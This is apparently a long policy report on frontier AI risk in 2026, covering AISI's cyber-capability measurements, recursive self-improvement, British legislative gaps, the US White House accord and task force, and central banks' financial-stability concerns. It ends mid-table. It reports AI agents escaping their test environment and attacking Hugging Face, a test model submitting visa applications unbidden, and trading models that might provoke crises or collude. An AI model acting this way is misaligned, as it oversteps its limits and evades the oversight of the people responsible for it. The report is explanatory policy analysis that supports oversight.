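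AISI measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen rate of success. The length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. It gives each model up to 2.5 million tokens per task, so that results are comparable over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes 80% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

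In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one, so a horizon of 16 minutes would reach about 45 or 94 minutes, respectively.

Two models then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's six longest tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. AISI could no longer measure the models' limits properly because it had no task longer than 12 hours. It also did not know whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

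These estimates are based on few long tasks and few models. The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the trend does not depend on one unusual result. The token limit makes the models look weaker than they are. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

### What a simulated attack leaves out

AISI uses simulated networks, or "cyber ranges", to test whether an agent can combine the skills that short tasks test separately. In 2025 models struggled to get past the early stages of one range. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

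Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But an attacker may need only one success, and even at a rate of 30%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one 97% of the time.

That calculation assumes nobody notices the failures, which is reasonable in AISI's ranges because they have no defenders. In a real company, a failed attempt might set off an alarm and lead staff to block the attacker. The simulated networks are also small, and the agent starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The ranges therefore show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but they are weak evidence that it could do so against a well-defended bank. The Hugging Face breach has since shown that agents can get into a real company's systems. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges.

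Restricting access to the best models gives defenders some time. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that an open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on the institute's cyber tests. The gap was six to ten months for models from early to mid-2025. If a dangerous ability appears in a restricted model in January, criminals might be able to download a model with a similar ability by the summer.

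### From test results to advice

AISI's findings go first to AI developers, who use them to fix weaknesses in their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The findings also go to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses.

The Mythos results led to public advice within days. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Kendall and Jarvis sent their letter to business leaders that month. The trade association techUK linked the letter to AISI's findings in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). AISI also used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, as it describes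 in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

By November ministers were dealing with a real attack, which forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, and that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown and that investigators had not established who was responsible. Some of the rise may reflect greater awareness. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that there was no evidence the attackers had taken personal data and that benefit payments continued.

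### The letter of 29 November

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), were most confident that companies already use AI to build their next models. They wrote that there was evidence of this speeding up development, but called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement.

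They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The techniques may still prove adequate, but developers of such systems cannot point to good evidence that they will.

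They concluded that, on the current course, AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee ...". They introduced this with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". That wording is honest but hard to plan with, because it could describe a 5% risk or a 50% one.

Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that he added his own claim that AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed these words to AISI's letter and so made the institute sound more certain than it was.

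### How AI might improve itself

Recursive self-improvement, the process that worried AISI's directors, would happen in steps:

1. AI systems take over part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. Their help produces a better model, or produces it sooner.
3. The better model takes over more of the research, including harder parts.
4. Each round speeds up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems.
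5. People become the slowest part of the process, so companies give them less to do.
6. Capabilities improve faster than people can test the models or develop new safeguards.

The first step has already happened, and AISI's letter supports the second. The fourth matters most, because without it AI could speed up research for a while without starting a self-sustaining loop. Suppose a new model takes ten months, with six months of research and four of training on a fixed number of chips. If AI makes the research ten times faster but training takes just as long, the whole process takes 4.6 months, which is about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast research could not bring it below four months.

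AI can already improve some designs without human help. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* An automatic evaluator scored each design and the model tried again, with no human input between rounds. AI research is harder to automate this way because testing a new training method on a large model can require an expensive training run.

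The growth in time horizons gives some evidence against a self-sustaining loop so far, because such a loop should keep shortening the doubling time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled at a consistent rate, about every 4.2 months, since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortens this only to 4 months. The faster pace on AISI's own cyber tasks began when developers introduced models that reason step by step, which is a more ordinary explanation than a loop.

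This evidence mostly predates the summer of 2026, so it is better evidence that a loop had not taken hold by the spring than that one will not start in 2027. The cyber results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 might be an early sign of acceleration. People still make the main decisions. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Such a wait interrupts the loop at the third step, but only at the company that adopts it.

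### Ten gaps in British law

The Commons committee began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and government officials, as the committee reported in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own models meet them.

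The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The table matches the ten gaps the committee identified with its main recommendations.

| Gap | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Ministers decide, using AISI's evidence and answering to Parliament |
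| No legal power to access models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check of safety claims | The regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, internal deployment and containment | Safeguards apply during development, and the regulator can pause high-risk training and tests |
| No required safety evidence before release | Developers must support their safety claims, with a new assessment after any material change |
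| No mandatory incident reports | Developers report incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a model | The regulator can delay or ban a release and suspend a service |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can undo | Stronger safeguards, and international cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Poor liability and redress | The law makes clear who is responsible along the supply chain and how people can obtain redress |
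| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff get protected channels for raising concerns |

These proposals would go well beyond California's SB 53, which lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. If ministers made that decision, voters would know whom to blame, but ministers would still need a method for setting the limit. The committee's proposal to cover near misses would also have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI found agents breaking out of their test environment weeks before the attack.

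*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that large developers have too much freedom to pass legal responsibility to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses are often less able to prevent harm.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also argued that Britain needs five approaches together, because each has limits on its own. Suppose a criminal uses a downloaded model to shut down a hospital's computers:

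- Targeted laws could have required safety tests before the developer released the model.
- A general duty to prevent harm could cover a danger that no specific rule mentions.
- Digital rights could give patients a way to seek a remedy.
- A criminal offence could punish the person who misused the model.
- An international convention could set rules for a developer based abroad.

The last of these matters a great deal because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and British law has limited reach over them. The committee wants ministers to publish their negotiating aims for the G20 within three months. It also insists that international talks must not delay safeguards in Britain.

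The committee presented safety rules as good for growth. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. The argument is plausible, but £400 billion is the top of a wide range. It is also an estimate of the total gain from AI, and does not show how much of that gain depends on regulation.

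### The government's answer

Burnham proposed four principles to the Liaison Committee. People must control AI at every level, which includes being able to notice and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies. AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

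Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. Britain takes over the group's presidency in 2027 and will host the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami where the presidency changes hands, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham will also chair a new AI Cabinet Committee.

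Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the plan. Donald Trump's support matters more because most frontier developers are American, but he had dismissed the need for international guardrails in September.

The government did not include a frontier AI bill in its announcement. It promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to strengthen their defences and report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would have to report the attack, but nothing in Downing Street's summary would require the agent's developer to do the same. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These measures should make attacks less damaging, but they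 do not give AISI or anyone else the right to inspect a model.

### Statutory powers or voluntary access?

The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that it has often worked. AISI tested Mythos, for example, when the European Commission could not. A company may also be more open with researchers who help it fix problems than with officials who can fine it. A law that named particular tests could soon be out of date. The government said in its 2025 factsheet that it preferred flexible regulation to "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules".

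But a company can stop cooperating at any time. Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI, according to a Financial Times report described in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Voluntary access is also least reliable for the models that most need testing, because a company that suspects its model is dangerous has the most to lose from an outside test. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

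The committee's plan addresses the worry about openness by keeping AISI as a research body and having a separate regulator issue the orders. Companies might still be more guarded with AISI if they expected it to pass on its findings, but the regulator could insist on access when they refused.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, raised a different objection to similar proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of such rules and small developers cannot. This is a good reason to limit the duties to the most dangerous systems, as the committee proposes for its safety assessments, but a weaker reason to impose none.

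Britain's limited reach is a harder problem. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, suggested making transparency a condition of operating in the country, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A developer might accept this to keep its British customers, or it might withhold its best models, in which case Britain could neither use nor test them.

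## The White House accord and task force

The US government treats frontier AI mainly as a matter of national security and competition with China, and leaves developers to manage most of the risks. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord has no legal force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a task force that is implementing it and is due to report on AI's risks in February 2027.

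### From safety tests to an AI race

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Three days later he told officials to write a plan for keeping America's lead in AI.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its opening statement, as reproduced by the blogger Chiang, describes unchallenged American leadership as "a national security imperative". According to Mondaq's article of the same name, the strategy is to speed up innovation, expand data centres and energy supply, and use diplomacy to get allies to support America's effort to stay ahead of China.

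The Plan also dealt with catastrophic risk, as a threat to national security. It warned that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it proposed measures in three areas:

- Evaluation: the federal testing centre would work with developers to test frontier models for these dangers, and would look for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' models.
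- Biosecurity: institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.
- Cyber risk: the Department of Homeland Security would run a centre for sharing information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure.

DNA screening is a good safeguard against biological weapons because it works whichever AI model a person has used, including an open-weight one. But a condition on federal funding does not apply to privately funded laboratories, and it would not stop an attacker who finds a supplier that doesn't screen.

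Mondaq reports that the standards institute was to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, always requires developers to assess whether their models could manipulate people on a large scale.

### Early access to new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine powerful models before release. He had planned to sign a stricter version on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that day that he did not want anything "to get in the way of that lead". The new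 version cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also had to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government early access.

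This threshold measures ability directly, so it could catch a model like DeepSeek's R1 that took relatively little computing power to train. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass it, but outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible. And because the test covers only cyber abilities, a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

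Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The order went further than the Action Plan, though a developer can still decline the evaluation.

### The federal testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as AI help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release.

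The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WSOC-TV. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most new documents. The change is likely to confuse readers, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability, while a federal paper on the risks of "super intelligence" might now be about ordinary chatbots.

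The centre's yearly budget is an eighth of the British institute's and 2% of the computing cost of the largest training runs of 2025. Rosen and Covino want Congress to provide $84 million, which would bring the centre roughly level with the British institute. The centre would still need a law giving it the right to test a model when the developer refuses.

### What the companies promised

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Each company promised four layers of control:

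- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

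The first layer applies during training, when a company may be the only one that knows what a model can do. If a company's agents find a way out of their test environment, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face, the monitoring should detect this and the internal team should close the gap. If the monitoring fails, an auditor may discover the weakness and report it to the board committee. But none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the owners of the computers the agents could reach.

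The quality of the audits will depend on choices that the accord leaves open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could hire specialists and give them full access to its models, while another could pay a firm to review its paperwork.

Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The promises could still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that advertised its commitment and then skipped the audits would risk FTC action.

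Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Biden also obtained voluntary safety promises from leading AI companies, in July and September 2023. The new accord is more specific about who checks the work inside a company. A broken promise could also do more harm now, because models are much more capable and agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

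### The task force and its deadlines

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Its 120 days therefore end on 12 February 2027, unless the White House extends them.

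CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the leaders divided the work.

| Work | Leader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | Put the companies' promises into practice |
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief | Develop a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks |
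| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office | Lead the committee on critical infrastructure |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC | Coordinate the FTC, the Justice Department and other agencies |
| Risk study | David Sacks | Assess AI's risks with the president's science advisers |

Michael's committee could do the most to fill the gap in the accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter raises the question of whether the law should require companies to notify the government about security breaches. But officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave industry as the primary manager of risk. It is chartered to recommend improvements that agencies can make under their existing powers. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting,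 according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

For now, the task force relies on warnings. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". California's law, by contrast, specifies how many days a company has to report an incident.

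On 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are supposed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. That is quick for a voluntary agreement, but hiring an auditor is much easier than completing a thorough audit or acting on a bad result.

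### The science advisers' review

The task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) to examine three areas: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends; and "model control and accountability". Loss of control fits most naturally under the third, though the phrase could also cover more ordinary questions, such as who pays when a model causes damage.

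PCAST can have up to 24 members from industry, universities and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). Particle News' *Trump Names Tech Titans to Science Advisory Council Focused on AI* reported that the first 13 members, named in March 2026, included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both later signed the accord for their companies. Sacks, who is leading the study, also co-chairs the council and reportedly helped stop the stricter order in May.

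These people know the industry well, but they would be helping to judge risks from products that make them money. Their involvement does not prove that the review will be biased. Company staff also comment on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report* but do not control its conclusions. The council could address much of the concern about bias by publishing its evidence and excluding executives from work on findings about their own companies.

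### The case for staying ahead

Clayton summarized the administration's main argument: "The risk of not being first is high." Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that falling behind would increase known and unknown dangers, especially from America's adversaries, and that being first would make them easier to address.

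The reasoning is that American rules apply mainly to American developers. If the rules slow these companies, Chinese developers may overtake them, and a hostile government might then have the best tools for cyberattacks or weapons research. America would also have less warning of what the newest models can do and fewer ways to defend itself. A government that took catastrophic risk seriously could still decide that a pause was more dangerous than continuing development.

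The administration also thinks much of the necessary law already exists. Clayton has argued that the government can use consumer-protection and product-liability law against harm from AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, and said the laboratories had to accept responsibility (The Straits Times, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*). Vice President JD Vance preferred working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

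The competition argument is strongest against a long pause that only America observes, and much weaker against modest duties. If a Chinese rival were four to seven months behind, as the open-weight model was in the British institute's cyber tests, a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of America's lead, and a 90-day review could use up three-quarters of it. These fractions overstate the loss, because a developer can continue its research and use the model internally while officials test it. A duty to report incidents would use up hardly any of the lead.

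America's lead over China also does little to prevent loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company, and the lead did not help it notice them sooner. Liability law is not enough for the largest risks either, since it mostly works after the harm has happened, and a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

### Calls for binding rules

Clayton compared AI with aviation, where he said the government had promoted both the industry and safety. The comparison supports his critics more than it supports him, because a manufacturer needs federal approval for a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Anthropic used the same comparison in June 2026 to argue for a federal testing regime.

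Anthropic had already asked the government in March 2025 to test domestic and foreign models for national security risks. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and much more electricity for AI. So a company can share the administration's aim of beating China and still want more government testing. OpenAI has since called for mandatory national requirements. Both companies would gain if one federal standard replaced many state laws, but they would also have to obey it.

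Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who sponsors a House bill on frontier AI, said the task force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Trump's record supports her point. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, and a later president could dissolve the task force just as quickly. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, asked whether the task force would produce real protections or be a public-relations exercise.

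Some experts think self-regulation can work if the government takes an active part. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, makes this argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). He wants companies to work with the government and others affected by AI.

The signatories promised to meet regularly and set safety standards, but competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company that fears such a lawsuit may slow down alone and lose customers, or not slow down at all. Congress could remove this legal risk by making the standards compulsory or protecting safety agreements from antitrust claims.

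## Central banks and financial stability bodies

Financial authorities worry less about what a single AI model can do than about whether AI could make many institutions fail together. They use "systemic risk" in its older sense of a shock that spreads because firms are linked, behave alike or depend on the same supplier. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for such risks. Its April 2025 report on AI, *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), mostly described possibilities to monitor. In November 2026, the FPC warned in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that more capable AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability".

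The committee starts from the fact that a financial system can fail even when each firm in it manages its own risks well. A fund that sells a falling bond protects itself, but it has little reason to consider how the sale affects the bond's other holders.

### Many firms acting on similar models

Investment firms whose AI models come from the same supplier, or learned from the same data, may all sell at once when bad news arrives. As prices fall, firms that bought with borrowed money have to sell more to repay their lenders, which pushes prices down further. If this happens in an important market, such as government bonds, companies and households may find it harder or more expensive to borrow.

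The timing of sales matters even when the total stays the same. Suppose ten firms each have to sell £100 million of the same bond within ten days, and buyers can absorb only £400 million a day at close to the normal price. If each firm independently picks a day at random, daily sales will peak at £200 million or £300 million about 87% of the time, and the chance that they exceed £400 million on any of the ten days is less than 2%. If all ten firms follow the same model and sell on the same day, sales will reach £1 billion, which is £600 million more than that limit.

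Problems in lending could develop more slowly. If many banks build their credit models on the same flawed open-source component, they will all misjudge the same borrowers. The FPC compared this to the years before 2008, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced risk. AI agents could also move customers' deposits between banks much faster than people do, leaving a bank and its regulator less time to respond. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) notes that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

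More speculatively, the FPC worried in 2025 that a trading model might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act to make one more likely. The committee also worried that models might learn to collude without their managers knowing.

There is little evidence yet that any of this is happening. The Bank found that trading firms mostly use the more autonomous systems for research, coding and surveillance, and it considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. In a survey published in October 2026, 46% of the financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These percentages don't measure how much money the agents control, so they can't show how much of a market might move together. The Bank is studying that question through Project Logos, a simulated market in which AI agents manage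 portfolios. It runs the project with the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

AI could also make firms less alike. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks, has said that AI could help investment managers tailor portfolios to each client. Better risk management might also leave fewer firms with debts that force them to sell assets. The FPC accepts both points and says the overall effect is uncertain.

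### Dependence on the same suppliers

Ten banks using ten different AI models could still lose service at the same time if all the models run on one company's cloud. During an outage, none of the banks would be able to move to another supplier quickly enough. If they use the models to process urgent payments, other businesses would not get their money on time.

This is the best-documented route, because similar failures have already happened without AI. In July 2024, a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike caused IT outages around the world and interrupted some banking and payment services. The Bank drew the same lesson from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. These incidents show how a failure spreads, but they did not threaten the financial system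 as a whole.

AI deepens banks' dependence on a few suppliers because few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so most banks have to buy access. Banks also find it hard to check what they have bought. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes a problem the International Monetary Fund identified with AI agents making payments. A payment system has to produce a predictable, legally certain result, while an AI model may respond differently to the same request. If an agent pays the wrong person, a bank also needs to know who authorised the agent and who has to return the money.

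Finance also depends on AI companies as borrowers. Milliken and Seers report that the largest data-centre builders were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. In July the Bank calculated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*. A loss of investor confidence in the companies' profits would be enough to cause such a fall, even if no AI system malfunctioned.

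### AI-assisted attacks on banks and payments

In the third route, an attacker uses AI to find a flaw in software that many banks share, then exploits it at several banks or at their common supplier before anyone has repaired it. Payments or trading stop. Other firms can't tell who is affected, so they hold back money from healthy banks too.

The FPC took this much more seriously after the British AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out long simulated attacks. In July the committee set out three scenarios:

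- In the best case, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. Firms still have to install fixes constantly, and some of the fixes cause outages.
- In the middle case, large banks defend themselves well, but attackers disrupt smaller suppliers or telecoms companies that many banks need.
- In the worst case, models get much better at hacking, attackers obtain them quickly, and the number of known but unrepaired flaws rises sharply. Attackers could then hit several firms at once and disrupt payments, trading and settlement.

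The middle scenario closely matches an IMF analysis from May 2026, which also emphasised shared dependencies.

The evidence for a flood of newly discovered software flaws is good. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to its maintainers. The security company Palo Alto Networks announced 26 vulnerabilities in May, compared with its usual fewer than five a month, and said that AI had found most of the underlying problems. None of these figures comes from an attack on a bank, and the FPC accepted that the institute's tests had not shown reliable success against well-defended targets.

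The discovery of many software flaws at once could cause problems for banks even without an attack. The CrowdStrike outage began when the cybersecurity company released a faulty update. If banks have to install far more updates and have less time to test each one, similar accidents will become more likely.

### Does AI help defenders more?

The strongest objection to these warnings is that banks can use the same technology to protect themselves. In the 2024 survey, 64% of firms used or planned to use AI for fraud detection and 62% for cybersecurity. Liz Oakes, a member of the FPC, has said that AI can help firms map their systems and find weaknesses they would otherwise miss, but called it "potentially a double-edged sword".

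The Bank says it doesn't yet know whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. That depends on how much further the models improve, how soon attackers get them and how quickly firms can repair their systems. Restricted access to the best models favours defenders for now, but the Bank expects this only to delay misuse.

Repair is often the slowest part of defence. A bank that learns of a flaw has to confirm it is real, find every system it affects, write or obtain a fix, test it and install it without interrupting services. AI that finds flaws faster therefore won't help much if the rest of the process stays the same. An attacker needs only one flaw that the bank has missed. Small firms find defence harder because they have fewer specialists, although their systems are often simpler. Banks would also create another shared dependency if they relied on the same few AI companies for their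 defences.

### What regulators did after Mythos

Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and recommended AI-specific stress tests. In April 2026 the Bank rejected the charge, saying it was already running scenario analyses and simulations, including tests of whether AI agents trade as a herd, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The criticism was partly fair, because the 2025 plan from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee consisted mainly of surveys and other monitoring.

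The authorities moved faster once the new models appeared. In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told firms to make sure their boards understood frontier AI, fix flaws more quickly, track software from outside suppliers, and be ready to recover from an attack. In July the Bank started a forum where regulators and firms with access to the most advanced models share what they learn. The European Central Bank asked euro-area banks for an action plan by 31 October, according to ChannelNews' *La stabilité du système financier mondial est menacé par l’IA*.

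FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for financial stability. He asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several companies or at a shared supplier (Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, 2026). *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (InfoCom, 2026) adds that many countries have no protocols for developing, releasing and using these models, and that Bailey wanted governments to make this a priority. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England and sits on the FPC, so the similar warnings from the FSB and the Bank are not independent evidence.

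In October 2026 a British industry group rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). An exercise planned for December will test how the authorities would handle several frontier AI incidents at once. The Bank of England will also include frontier AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and outages. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

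Nearly all of this concerns how financial firms prepare. The British regulators are consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance that explains existing requirements and adds no rules. New rules for agents may follow. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) described this as her first signal that AI needed its own regulation.

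### Which tools could reach an AI developer?

Financial authorities have more practical experience of preparing for sudden failures than most bodies that work on AI risk. The table shows the main British tools and whether they apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Tool | What it does | Reach over an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
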